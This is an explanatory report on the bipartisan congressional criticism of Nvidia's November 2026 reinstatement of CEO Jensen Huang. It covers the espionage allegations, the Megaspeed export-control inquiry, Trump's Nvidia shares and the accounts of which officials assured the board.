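# The reaction in Congress to Nvidia's reinstatement of Jensen Huang in November 2026

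## What happened at Nvidia between November 12 and November 23, 2026?

Nvidia is the world's dominant maker of AI chips. Jensen Huang co-founded it and ran it for 33 years. He resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, after press reports of an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom US intelligence officials suspected of spying for Beijing. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23 and said that input from senior US officials had satisfied it that his return posed no national security risk. Members of Congress from both parties attacked the decision the same day. They asked what those officials had told the board, and they connected the episode with the wider question of how China has been getting American AI chips that US rules restrict.

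### The chips and the rules on selling them

Nvidia first designed its chips for video games. Drawing a moving scene takes many small calculations at once, and so does training an AI model, so the same kind of chip works for both. AI developers such as OpenAI and Meta now buy them, as Delaney noted in *This billionaire CEO just admitted to cheating on his wife* (2026). In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia took in a record $115.8 billion, slightly more than double the figure a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centers, according to Hanson's *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*.

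Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced of these chips through export controls, rules that forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries or buyers without a license from the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. The United States also has a trade blacklist, the Entity List. Exporting to a company on that list requires a license, so a listing can cut off a buyer in Singapore as well as one in Shanghai.

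The Associated Press explained in *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (2026) that the controls are meant to protect technology at the core of the AI race. Lawmakers also fear that the chips will end up serving China's military. The controls allow some legal trade. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the same record quarter, but told investors in November that it was no longer shipping them.

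### Alice Huang and Megaspeed

The businesswoman in the press reports is Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen who also goes by Huang Le. She is not related to Jensen Huang. She was a senior executive at Megaspeed, a computing company in Singapore and an Nvidia customer. The Associated Press has called her Megaspeed's chief executive, while most outlets describe her as an executive or former executive.

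Megaspeed buys Nvidia chips and sells computing power to customers that include Chinese companies such as Alibaba, the e-commerce group, Delaney wrote, citing the *Sydney Morning Herald*. Such customers have remote access, meaning they use chips in another country over the internet, so no hardware has to enter China. US authorities have been investigating a separate issue, possible diversion, which means moving controlled chips to a buyer or country that had no permission to receive them, often through intermediaries.

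Megaspeed has bought more than $4.8 billion of advanced Nvidia chips since June 2024, according to a *New York Times* figure that lawmakers cited in a November 11 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The Justice Department says it is conducting a criminal investigation into possible export control violations involving the company, which the Commerce Department had looked into earlier. Megaspeed denies buying Nvidia's most advanced chips in order to transfer them to China, according to a *Washington Examiner* report cited in Inquisitr's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump pressed board* (2026).

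### From the first report to the resignation

The story became public on October 29, when *The New York Times* reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset "funneling information to Beijing" (quoted in Political Wire, *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot*, 2026). An asset supplies a spy agency with information or help, usually without being one of its officers. The newspaper wrote that officials discovered her close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive while they had her under surveillance. On November 6 it reported that China's main intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, had recruited her. Moon compared the ministry to the CIA in *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (2026).

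Huang responded on Sunday, November 8, in an email to employees that Nvidia published as *A Message to Our Company*. "I was unfaithful to my wife," he wrote. He did not name Alice Huang. He wrote that the board had begun an independent investigation into the national security concerns, and that he supported it and would cooperate fully.

The board announced the investigation the same day. A committee of independent directors would oversee it with the help of outside lawyers. Nvidia said the board had "no reason to believe that either national security or NVIDIA secrets were compromised" and had confidence in Huang. The inquiry was only starting, so this statement reflected what the directors already believed rather than anything the inquiry had found. On November 10 the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York, and his law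 firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to conduct the investigation.

The board's confidence in Huang lasted about three days. Reports of further affairs followed, including one with an executive who reported to him. According to a regulatory filing that Hanson cited, the board accepted his resignation on November 11. Nvidia announced it on the morning of November 12, effective immediately, and gave no reason. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive while keeping her old job. Harvey C. Jones, a director since 1993, became the board's first chair. The board began searching for a permanent successor inside and outside the company.

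Coverage differs slightly on how long Huang was gone, depending on the starting date. He was gone for 12 days counting from the board's acceptance on November 11, or 11 days counting from the announcement on November 12. The Associated Press wrote of an 11-day period of disorder in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026).

Nvidia's shares fell when trading opened on November 12. Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) notes that the Associated Press put the drop at 14% and NBC News at 12%. By midday the shares were down only about 4%, but the company's market value still fell below $4 trillion.

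### A refusal, then a unanimous vote

Many people in the technology industry wanted Huang back. Elon Musk said he had signed a petition for his return. Paul Graham, who founded the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in tech except the board thought the board had made a huge mistake. Others took Huang's departure as final. Dan Ives, a Wall Street analyst and one of Nvidia's best-known enthusiasts, told *Newsweek* on November 15 that he saw "no chance" of a return, even with pressure from major shareholders.

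On the morning of November 17, Huang made the offer himself in a post on X. He wrote that he had made "serious mistakes" in his personal life and had created problems for the board. He said he would be honored to come back if the directors decided that this was in the best interest of shareholders, employees, the company and the country.

Jones replied within hours, at the start of Nvidia's quarterly call with financial analysts. He said the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He also gave the first official reason for the departure, saying Huang had resigned voluntarily after disclosing personal behavior "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms". Jones did not mention Alice Huang or any breach of security, and he said he would not take questions about the resignation or the investigation.

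Earlier that day the board had set up a permanent committee to oversee Nvidia's policies on national security and export controls, separate from the committee investigating what happened with Huang. Nvidia named Suzanne Nora Johnson as chair of the new committee and Stephen C. Neal and John O. Dabiri as its other members. The company's national security and trade compliance teams would report to it as well as to the chief executive.

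On Monday, November 23, six days after the refusal, the directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as president, chief executive and board member, effective immediately. President Trump had publicly called for Huang's reinstatement the day before, as Orton reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026), and took credit for it afterwards.

The board explained its decision in two sentences. In the first, it said that after a series of discussions and meetings with Huang, it was now satisfied about his "candor and ability to lead NVIDIA". In the second, which Congress focused on, it said it had heard from "senior levels of the United States government" before deciding, and that this "input" had left it "confident that Mr. Huang's reinstatement poses no national security risk".

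In the second sentence, the board did not name an official or agency, describe the government's input, or say whether it came in writing. The directors attributed their conclusion about risk to what the government had told them rather than to their own inquiry, which was still open. In the same announcement, the board reiterated that the investigation "will proceed to conclusion", with Huang's support and cooperation. The directors also did not say how they now regarded the breach of the code of conduct that Jones had cited on November 17.

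The decision came with some safeguards. Jones stayed on as chair, and Kress went back to being only chief financial officer. The new security committee was hiring lawyers with national security experience, who would retain expert advisors. Nvidia also said it would look for a chief compliance officer, a new position, and continue to cooperate with government investigations.

Investors welcomed the reinstatement. Nvidia's shares were up 29% just before the New York market opened on November 23 and roughly 34% at midday, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. Because Nvidia is so large, the jump lifted the whole market, and the S&P 500 rose 5%. The gain was far bigger than the loss on the day of the resignation, partly because the shares had fallen sharply in the week between. Some investors had feared that without Huang, Nvidia would stop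 supporting the many smaller AI companies it invests in. Even after the jump, the share price was well below its October record.

Several corporate governance specialists were more critical, telling CBS News that the reversal damaged the board's credibility and cast doubt on its willingness to enforce the company's own rules (*Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission has opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors.

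### What is established, alleged and denied

Huang admitted infidelity on November 8, and by early December he had publicly acknowledged the relationship with Alice Huang by name, as CNA reported in *Nvidia CEO said he was not 'in love' with Alice Huang* (2026).

Whether she worked for Chinese intelligence is less certain than many headlines suggest. *The New York Times* wrote that American officials had "concluded" that she did. CBS News wrote that US intelligence "suspects" it, and Hanson attributed the suspicion to "some officials". Attorney General Todd Blanche told reporters in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion on whether she was a spy. These accounts can all be accurate, because an intelligence agency may form a judgment from intercepted messages or secret informants, while a prosecutor needs evidence that can prove a case in court. On November 22, the night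 before the reinstatement, *The New York Times* added that she had been in contact with China's spy agency for more than a year during the affair. The public knows of this intelligence mainly from what officials told newspapers. China has dismissed the allegations.

Megaspeed is also accused of diverting chips to China. This allegation is separate from the one that Alice Huang was an intelligence asset, and either could be true without the other. The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation, but that does not establish that Megaspeed diverted chips, and the company denies it.

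The most serious possibility for Nvidia is that Huang gave her confidential information, or knew that chips were going to China. He denies passing on secrets, and repeated the denial on December 3, as webindia123 reported in *I made serious mistakes* (2026). Hanson wrote that, as of mid-November, no publicly disclosed evidence had established that he knowingly helped Chinese intelligence. A person can also help a foreign service without realizing it, by talking freely to someone he trusts, and an assurance that Huang acted lawfully would not rule that out.

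### A Congress about to change hands

Democrats won both the House of Representatives and the Senate in the November midterm elections, but Republicans hold the majority in both chambers until January 2027. Nvidia reinstated Huang during this transition.

The majority party chairs each committee, and the chair largely decides what the committee investigates and whom it calls to testify. The senior minority member is called the ranking member. Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, is the outgoing chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, is to succeed him. Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, is to take over the House oversight committee.

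Republican chairs therefore ran the first round of questioning. Before the board reversed itself, Huang had already agreed to a closed-door, transcribed interview on December 1 with the House committees on foreign affairs, intelligence and competition with China. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was to follow on December 2. Huang had also agreed to testify before Scott's committee, and on the day of the reinstatement Scott announced a public hearing for December 3, a month before Warren was due to replace him as chair.

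## Who in Congress criticized the reinstatement, and what did each object to?

Nvidia announced Huang's return before the US stock market opened on November 23. By that evening, at least 11 Democrats and nine Republicans in Congress had criticized the decision or demanded answers about it. Their objections differed, and several members did not say that Huang should leave.

Elizabeth Warren, who is to chair the Senate Banking Committee from January, called the decision "reckless". She said Nvidia's board still owed Congress answers about the company's compliance with export controls, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers criticise Nvidia decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). She had been pressing the company on this since long before the scandal, so her complaint does not depend on Alice Huang's work for Chinese intelligence. On June 1 she wrote to Tim Teter, Nvidia's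 general counsel, and Brooke Seawell, who chairs the board's audit committee. She questioned whether Nvidia's public statements about the diversion of chips to China were accurate and cited recent criminal cases over chip smuggling, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026). On November 23 she also asked the administration to name the officials behind the assurance given to the board about the risk of reinstating Jensen Huang.

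Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer of New York mainly criticized Trump, accusing him of putting "his own financial interests and the needs of his billionaire buddies" ahead of national security (Walker and Lotz, *Schumer puts Nvidia, Trump on notice after Huang reinstatement*, 2026). He promised that Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, would use their "full power" to investigate wrongdoing by the administration, Huang and other Nvidia executives.

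The best-known Republican response came from Senator John Cornyn of Texas, who wrote on X, "No national security risk? Based on what?" He also asked whether the FBI had given Huang a defensive briefing, which warns someone that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them, and said he had "many questions about corporate governance as well". He did not call for Huang's removal, as Mollman noted in *Full List of Republicans Breaking With Trump Over Jensen Huang's Nvidia Return*.

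Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, opposed Huang's return outright. He wrote that a Chinese spy had "compromised and exploited" Huang and that the company should have found another leader. He called the administration's wish to rescue Huang "inexplicable" and thought the directors should have disregarded it. He also wanted to know who had approved sales of advanced chips to China. Mollman pointed out that no public evidence establishes that a spy compromised Huang.

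### Security risk and blackmail

Kevin Cramer, a Republican senator from North Dakota, wrote that the risk of extortion by "a Chinese asset" was "risk enough to not rehire Huang", according to ABC News' *Some Republicans condemn Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia after Trump steps in* (2026). He added that the worst part was "what we may never know".

China can no longer blackmail Huang by threatening to reveal the affair, because newspapers reported it more than three weeks before the reinstatement. If China still has a hold over him, it would have to come from something the public has not learned, such as confidential information he gave away. Huang denies passing on secrets, and nobody has published evidence that he did. Cramer's last remark suggests that he was thinking of something undisclosed like this.

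Cramer also warned that Nvidia was hiring a chief executive who "may very well be convicted" of breaking espionage and export control laws, in the United States or elsewhere. This warning went far beyond the evidence, since prosecutors have not charged Huang with any crime.

Several critics stated as fact that Alice Huang was a spy. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who is likely to chair the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said Jensen Huang had had an affair with "a Chinese spy" while working to get China as many AI chips as possible. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican in the House, objected on November 22, after Trump called for Jensen Huang's return but before the board acted. "Ummm… she was, and is, a spy," he posted, contradicting Trump, who had told reporters on November 16, "I don't know that she is a spy. I really don't."

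Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat who is to chair the House Intelligence Committee, was more careful, although he has been receiving intelligence briefings on the case. On November 23 he said only that the board might be convinced but Congress still had questions. Six days later, on CNN, he said he wanted to ask what Huang had told Alice Huang, and whether she had pressed him to sell chips to companies that passed them on to China. "We do not have all the facts," he said, according to ABC News' *White House downplays security risk of Jensen Huang's affair* (2026). If Himes still considers these questions open after his briefings, colleagues who have publicly answered them either way are probably going beyond what the government knows.

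### The board's reversal and its haste

John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, criticized the board. He thought Huang had been right to step down, but could not understand why the directors had brought him back 11 days after announcing his departure, with their own investigation still under way. They had ruled out a return only a week earlier. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia sparks bipartisan backlash on Capitol Hill* (Kight, Solender and Santaliz, 2026) quotes Curtis's statement to Axios: "I'd like to know what changed." He also asked what the assurance consisted of and who had given it.

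Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, called the decision "irresponsible" because the board made it before Congress had heard from Huang. Three House committees were due to interview him eight days later. The directors had no duty to wait, and they might have learned little from a closed-door interview, but waiting would have delayed their decision only briefly. Dingell wanted them to explain why they had gone ahead with serious security questions unanswered. Richard Neal, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited the board's reference to "senior levels of the United States government" as one of many reasons for Congress to demand answers.

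Aya Ibrahim told Walker and Lotz that she suspected the previous week's fall in the stock market had driven the hurried decision. Ibrahim is a former State Department adviser now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. The directors did not mention the market when they explained their decision.

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to Huang's conduct as an executive, citing affairs with subordinates as well as the one with Alice Huang. Drawing on his own time as a director of a public company, he wrote that Huang's "behavior does not support reinstatement". Ricketts also said that the board had described this behavior as lacking "candor". In their November 23 statement, the directors said they were satisfied with Huang's candor, which at least implied an earlier problem. On November 29, Ricketts told Fox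 News that Huang "has no credibility" and that Nvidia should have fired him permanently.

His objection would hold even if Huang posed no security risk, because an employee who breaks the code of conduct would normally expect the company to apply it.

### The unfinished investigations

The Republicans with the most power to question Huang before January said that his reinstatement settled nothing, without saying whether he should have the job.

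Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the controversy over Nvidia and Megaspeed "just the tip of the iceberg" and said it was "not resolved because Jensen Huang has his job back", the Associated Press reported. He also promoted the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make chipmakers track where their advanced processors end up, according to Reuters' *US legislators criticise Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (2026).

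Three House chairmen issued a joint statement: John Moolenaar of Michigan (select committee on China), Rick Crawford of Arkansas (Intelligence Committee) and Brian Mast of Florida (Foreign Affairs Committee). They said the reinstatement and the board's "brief internal investigation" did not erase the national security questions. The word "brief" suggests the investigation was over, but Nvidia had said it would continue. The chairmen also promised to get answers on the "mass smuggling of NVIDIA products" and on the Chinese military's use of them. They treated the smuggling as a fact, but the case against Megaspeed remains an allegation, which the company denies.

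A spokesperson for the House Intelligence Committee told Kight and colleagues that Huang's return "changes nothing". The three committees had demanded answers from him while he was chief executive and kept pursuing him after he resigned. His appearances before Congress remained scheduled.

### Presidential interference and money

Trump openly took credit for the decision. "I convinced them. I made the deal," he told CNBC on November 23, saying he had spoken to the directors "directly and indirectly", according to WDBO's *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026). He also told CNBC that he did not think the board would have acted without him. The news site Semafor reported that he had joined the board's deliberations by telephone. Democrats therefore did not have to prove that he had intervened, and they argued about his reasons.

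Robert Garcia, the incoming chair of the House oversight committee, said that Trump's involvement raised "serious national security and corruption questions". He objected to any president taking part in board decisions at a company he has invested in. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the incoming chair of the Senate Finance Committee, said the episode showed that under Trump "our national security is for sale". Greg Meeks of New York, the ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked why Trump had "put his thumb on the scale" for Huang and why his administration had failed to restrict China's access to sensitive technology.

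Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised an investigation of "business malfeasance" at Nvidia and of what he called a "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his department.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, made the most specific accusation, that Trump was selling out national security "to keep the stock market high" and "probably" for a donation to the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. He also told Congress to investigate "what stock positions took place before the announcement", since anyone who knew of the decision early could have bought Nvidia shares and made a large profit. In the remarks the Associated Press quoted, he did not accuse anyone in particular of doing so.

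White House spokesman Davis Ingle rejected the criticism as an attempt by Democrats and the press to "fabricate conflicts of interest". He said Trump acts only in the best interests of the American public.

### Trump's Nvidia shares

The president does own Nvidia stock. He held at least $12 million of it at the end of 2025, according to an ABC News review of his annual financial disclosure carried by WDBO. These disclosures give ranges rather than exact amounts, so later estimates are wide. *The Washington Post* calculated that he held between $13 million and $62 million at the end of August 2026, up from between $615,000 and $1.3 million at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Disclosure Review Suggests Trump Held Up to $62 Million in Nvidia Stock* (2026). By those estimates, the holding grew at least tenfold in 20 months.

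Trump's investment accounts also made at least 103 purchases and sales of Nvidia stock between January 2025 and August 2026, worth between $27 million and $97.5 million in total, according to a CNBC count that EconoTimes reported in *Trump Investment Accounts Logged 103 Nvidia Trades Through August* (2026).

The White House maintains that neither Trump nor his family can direct or influence these trades. Ingle said outside financial institutions manage the accounts, using computer models that copy well-known stock indexes. One of the filings fits that description fairly well. In the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Personnel Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026), Trump reported buying between $1 million and $5 million of Nvidia stock on February 10, 2026, and shares in the same range of value that day in at least a dozen other companies, including Boeing, Costco and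 Adobe. That looks more like a manager filling a broad portfolio than a bet on Nvidia. Nvidia is also a common holding because it is so large, and ABC News noted that it makes up a small part of Trump's investments.

Garcia's objection applies even when Trump's holdings are independently managed, because he gains when the price rises and can know what he owns, since he certifies the disclosure reports himself. Independent management only rebuts the charge that he picks the shares. CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock* made the same point, that he stood to lose large sums from Huang's departure and to profit from Huang's return.

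Nvidia's shares closed up more than 30% on November 23, which would have given Trump a one-day paper gain of roughly $4 million to $19 million on a holding worth between $13 million and $62 million. The true figure could be lower, since the shares had been falling before the reinstatement and his accounts may have traded since August. The jump mostly restored what shareholders had lost since November 12, so Trump ended the episode roughly where he had started, but he might well have been millions of dollars poorer if Huang had not returned.

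This is a conflict of interest, but it does not show that the money motivated Trump. The main federal conflict-of-interest law, which bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, does not cover the president. Trump also had an obvious political reason to want a higher share price, because much of his economic policy depends on the growth of AI. Gallego's question about trading just before the announcement remains unanswered for Trump's accounts, because filings lag behind trades and the published ones go only as far as September.

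### The ballroom donation

Nvidia gave $25 million toward the ballroom. Huang had said publicly that the company was contributing, but not how much. The amount became known in October 2026, before the scandal, when *The Washington Post* obtained a confidential list of donors (Stanciuc, *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump’s ballroom, Washington Post says*, 2026).

More details about the donation emerged in December. Meeks said Huang had told House investigators that the Trump administration sought it, according to The Asian Age's *US Lawmaker* (2026). NBC News, citing someone familiar with the matter, reported that Meredith O'Rourke, Trump's longtime political fundraiser, had asked for the money. Fundraising records obtained by the *Post* showed that Nvidia had asked to stay anonymous, according to The Intellectualist's *Nvidia Sought Secrecy for $25 Million Trump Ballroom Donation,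 Records Show* (2026).

The timing makes the donation awkward. The request came in October 2025, when Trump was deciding whether Nvidia could sell more advanced chips in China, and Nvidia paid. On December 8, 2025, Trump said the company could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026). Warren had already linked the donation to chip sales when Trump cleared a sale of advanced chips to China. She said the decision might help Trump win favor with Nvidia's chief executive, "who is helping to bankroll the Trump ballroom", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on President Trump’s Clearing the Sale*.

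People raising money for the president asked Nvidia for $25 million while he was weighing a decision that could be worth billions of dollars to the company. That is improper, whatever anyone intended. But no published document or testimony shows that anyone offered Nvidia the approval in exchange for the money, or that Trump would have decided differently without it. Apple gave the same amount, which suggests that the fundraisers were asking large companies in general rather than charging Nvidia for permission to sell chips.

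The donation's link to the reinstatement is even weaker. Trump's team asked for the donation 13 months before the board took Huang back, and none of the reports describes a new gift. The donation may have earned Huang some goodwill, but Gallego was guessing when he said "probably." He also accused Trump of wanting to keep the stock market high, which is close to what Trump and his aides have argued openly.

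### Where the parties differed

Members of both parties wanted to know the basis for the assurance and wanted tighter export controls. Cramer called for "the strictest export controls possible", and Schumer offered to work with Republicans to keep powerful technology away from the Chinese military. Warren had already joined Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican on the Banking Committee, in questioning Nvidia's sales to China.

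Republican and Democratic critics differed over Trump. Republicans mostly objected to the security risks, the board's conduct and the missing chips. Bacon also criticized the administration directly, calling its support for Huang "inexplicable". Democrats thought the president was acting for money, but no Republican accused him of that in the statements quoted here.

Most Republican leaders said little. The Associated Press noted on the afternoon of November 23 that the more forceful Republican criticism came particularly from members who were leaving Congress. Cornyn had lost his primary after Trump endorsed his opponent, Bacon was retiring, and Huizenga had lost his seat to a Democrat, so none of them needed Trump's support any longer.

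That explains only some of the criticism. Cotton and the three House chairmen also criticized the reinstatement, though they avoided blaming Trump. Curtis and Cramer are staying in the Senate, but both won terms in 2024 and do not face voters again until 2030, after Trump's term ends, so they too could risk annoying him.

### The case for bringing Huang back

Trump defended the reinstatement mainly on economic grounds. He called the board's decision "correct and proper" and said the country needed Huang's leadership for the sake of Nvidia and the American economy. Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, told *Newsweek* that Trump had been "totally involved" and called the reinstatement a "great decision". "We have to protect our geniuses," Cheung said.

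On December 3, the day of Huang's Senate hearing, Trump made the argument at greater length. He called Huang the "Babe Ruth" of the chip industry and warned of a "complete market collapse" if Nvidia suffered further, as Gooding reported in *Thomas Massie and Donald Trump find common ground on Jensen Huang scandal* (2026). He accepted that Congress should investigate, and said the inquiry should be "strong, tough, and concise". He said Congress should end it and let Huang work if it found nothing important. He argued that the race to build the most powerful AI is a matter of national security, so losing the best chip executive in the world would be a security risk.

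The market supports part of this, since investors clearly believe that Huang matters a great deal to Nvidia, and the wider economy has come to depend on the company. But an extremely valuable chief executive can still be a security risk, and his value makes him a more attractive target for foreign spies. Ibrahim drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, telling Walker and Lotz that "no one person should wield that kind of influence".

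On November 29, Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, told CNN that the government would have to tighten its controls if some of the latest chips had reached "bad hands", directly or through data centers. He did not confirm that this had happened. He argued that even if older chips had leaked, China would only briefly narrow the American lead because chip technology moves so quickly. That argument is reasonable for a single shipment, but much less reassuring if the smuggling continues and each new generation leaks in turn.

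On CBS the same day, Hassett defended Trump's pressure on the board. "You don't want the government telling everybody who should be CEO," he said, but you also don't want people losing their jobs "because they have the wrong facts". His mention of wrong facts fits poorly with the breach of company rules that Jones had cited and with Huang's admission of infidelity.

The closest thing to support in Congress came from Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who has often clashed with Trump and who lost his primary to a candidate Trump backed. "I think it's all about nothing," he told the celebrity news site TMZ in an interview published on December 2. According to TMZ's *Rep. Thomas Massie Scoffs at NVIDIA Scandal* (2026), he said that some of the technology in question was on sale at Best Buy and called the scandal an excuse to centralize power over AI. Best Buy does sell Nvidia's graphics cards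 for home computers, but the dispute over Megaspeed concerns chips for data centers.

Massie objected to export controls. He argued that China will build its own chips whatever the United States does, and that "you can't ban math". He thought restrictions aimed at China would keep AI from Americans. He called trying to hold China back "a joke", whereas Trump wants Nvidia to "dominate China". In the remarks that Gooding and TMZ reported, Massie did not say whether the board was right to reinstate Huang.

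## Which officials reassured Nvidia's board, and what did they know?

On November 23 Warren said the administration had to tell Congress "what 'input' was given and by which senior officials" to support Huang's reinstatement, Kight and colleagues reported. She took the word "input" from the board's statement, which Neal also cited. Cornyn wanted to know what the finding of no risk was based on, and whether the FBI had ever given Huang a defensive briefing. Schumer and Bacon pressed other points, mainly Trump's finances and Huang's fitness for the job.

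By December 6, the public had only a partial account of who had reassured Nvidia's board. Trump had said that his administration gave the directors an assurance, and Huang had testified that Vice President JD Vance offered one. Attorney General Todd Blanche had reportedly told Trump and Vance that he had no evidence that Huang posed a security risk. But the Justice Department had not formally investigated Huang, and Blanche based his conclusion on investigations of two Nvidia customers.

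### The calls before the vote

Trump had known about the affair since May, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed him on it, according to a *New York Times* report cited in AsiaOne's *How the Trump administration determined Jensen Huang is not a national security threat* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation. A photograph in Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (2026) shows Trump presenting Huang with the National Medal of Science on October 8. So well before Nvidia's directors asked about the risk, Trump apparently saw no reason to keep his distance from Huang.

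Huang told House investigators on December 1 that Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were his two main contacts in the administration. He had spoken with Trump a handful of times in the year before the scandal, usually by phone, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (2026).

Two days later, at the Senate hearing, Mark Warner of Virginia asked Huang whom he had spoken with between his resignation and his return. *Sex-Mad CEO Confesses to Secret Emergency Calls With Trump* (Ewall-Wice, 2026) reports that Huang named Trump and Vance. Huang said Trump had called twice. In the first call, Trump asked about Huang's family and said he would be "delighted" to see him come back.

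Vance called once, and Huang's description of that call is the most specific sworn evidence about the assurance. Huang testified that Vance offered the directors "access to the administration" if they would find it helpful. He also testified that Vance said the administration was willing to assure them that Huang's return would not pose a national security risk.

By Huang's account, Vance had already reached a conclusion about Huang's reliability and offered it to Huang himself. The conclusion may have been right, but a board that wants an independent opinion of its former chief executive would normally get it without going through him. Trump has said that the directors asked for an assurance, which is compatible with Huang's account if they asked after learning of Vance's offer.

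Administration officials spent the weekend of November 21 and 22 planning Huang's return, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Blanche gave Trump and Vance his view of the evidence that weekend, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's Reuters article. On Sunday Trump publicly called for Huang's reinstatement, and he spoke with Huang again that night.

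The directors met late on Sunday. Trump dialed in to argue for Huang, according to a Semafor report described in *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia's board before Jensen Huang's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The directors then voted unanimously to take Huang back.

Although the vote was unanimous, Semafor had reported the previous week that some directors were still pushing for Huang's return after the board publicly ruled it out. Stanciuc wrote that the directors who opposed him had also lost a leading candidate for the job when Rene Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, signed a new contract there. The board was therefore already split and running short of alternatives when it received the assurance.

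### What the directors heard

Top administration officials told Nvidia's board that Huang was not facing any criminal charges and that they did not believe he was a national security risk, according to sources who spoke to ABC News for *Trump administration assured Nvidia Huang wasn't facing criminal charges, sources say* (2026). The Justice Department can check whether Huang faces charges, but whether he is a security risk is a judgment about what he might do or what others might do to him.

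Trump told CNBC on the morning of the reinstatement that "they did ask for assurance on the national security threat" and that his administration had given it, "at least with everything we know, and we know a lot".

That assurance covers only what the government knew at the time. The board included no such limit when it announced that the directors were confident Huang's return posed "no national security risk". Either the directors heard something firmer in private than Trump described in public, or they dropped the qualification when they wrote their announcement.

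Trump also told CNBC that "we've done a very thorough investigation" and that Huang "did nothing wrong", according to the interview transcript in ChinaTechNews.com's *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). The one exception he gave was bad judgment in "somewhat unrelated incidents". He did not say who carried out the investigation.

### Did Trump or Vance call the board?

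Accounts conflict over who spoke to the directors. Semafor's source said Trump was on the phone with them. When CNBC asked Trump whether he had phoned the board himself, he would not say. "I was represented at the board," he answered, according to Talking Points Memo's *JD Vance's Role in the Nvidia Affair Revealed in Closed Door Testimony* (2026). In the same interview, he credited Vance and other top officials with helping deal with the matter.

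Ro Khanna, a California Democrat and the ranking member of the House select committee on China, gave another version after questioning Huang on December 1. He told CNN that the biggest thing he had learned was that Vance "actually made the phone call to Nvidia's board" to reassure and persuade the directors. In *Jensen Huang Reveals That Vance, Not Trump, Made Call to Nvidia Board* (2026), Yee of the entertainment news site TheWrap took this to mean that Vance had called instead of Trump.

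Trump and Vance may both have called the board. Trump said he had been talking to the board "directly and indirectly", and a call from Vance would count as indirect. Huang had left the board by then, so he would know about calls to the directors mainly from what others told him. In his public testimony he described only Vance's call to him. The White House has confirmed that Trump was "totally involved", but not that he dialed into the meeting.

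Huang testified that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return for his help. On December 3, Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, asked Huang why his return mattered so much to the president. Huang said that Trump had made no deal in exchange for helping him and that Warnock would have to ask Trump why he claimed otherwise. Huang also told Warner that neither Trump nor Vance had offered to help him with the congressional hearings.

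| Official | Reported role | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Gave the board an assurance and spoke to directors "directly and indirectly" | On the record, in a CNBC interview (Stanciuc) |
| Donald Trump | Dialed into the board meeting on November 22 | Anonymous, from Semafor (Stanciuc) |
| Donald Trump | Called Huang twice before the reinstatement | Sworn, from Huang (Ewall-Wice) |
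| JD Vance | Told Huang that the board could have access to officials and an assurance | Sworn, from Huang (Ewall-Wice) |
| JD Vance | Phoned the board to reassure and persuade it | On the record but secondhand, from Khanna (Talking Points Memo) |
| Todd Blanche | Told Trump and Vance that he had no evidence that Huang posed a security risk | Anonymous, from Reuters (AsiaOne) |
| Marco Rubio | Briefed Trump on the affair in May | *New York Times* report, cited by Reuters (AsiaOne) |
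| Howard Lutnick | Was one of Huang's two main contacts in the administration; any part in the assurance is unclear | Sworn, from Huang (Mollman) |
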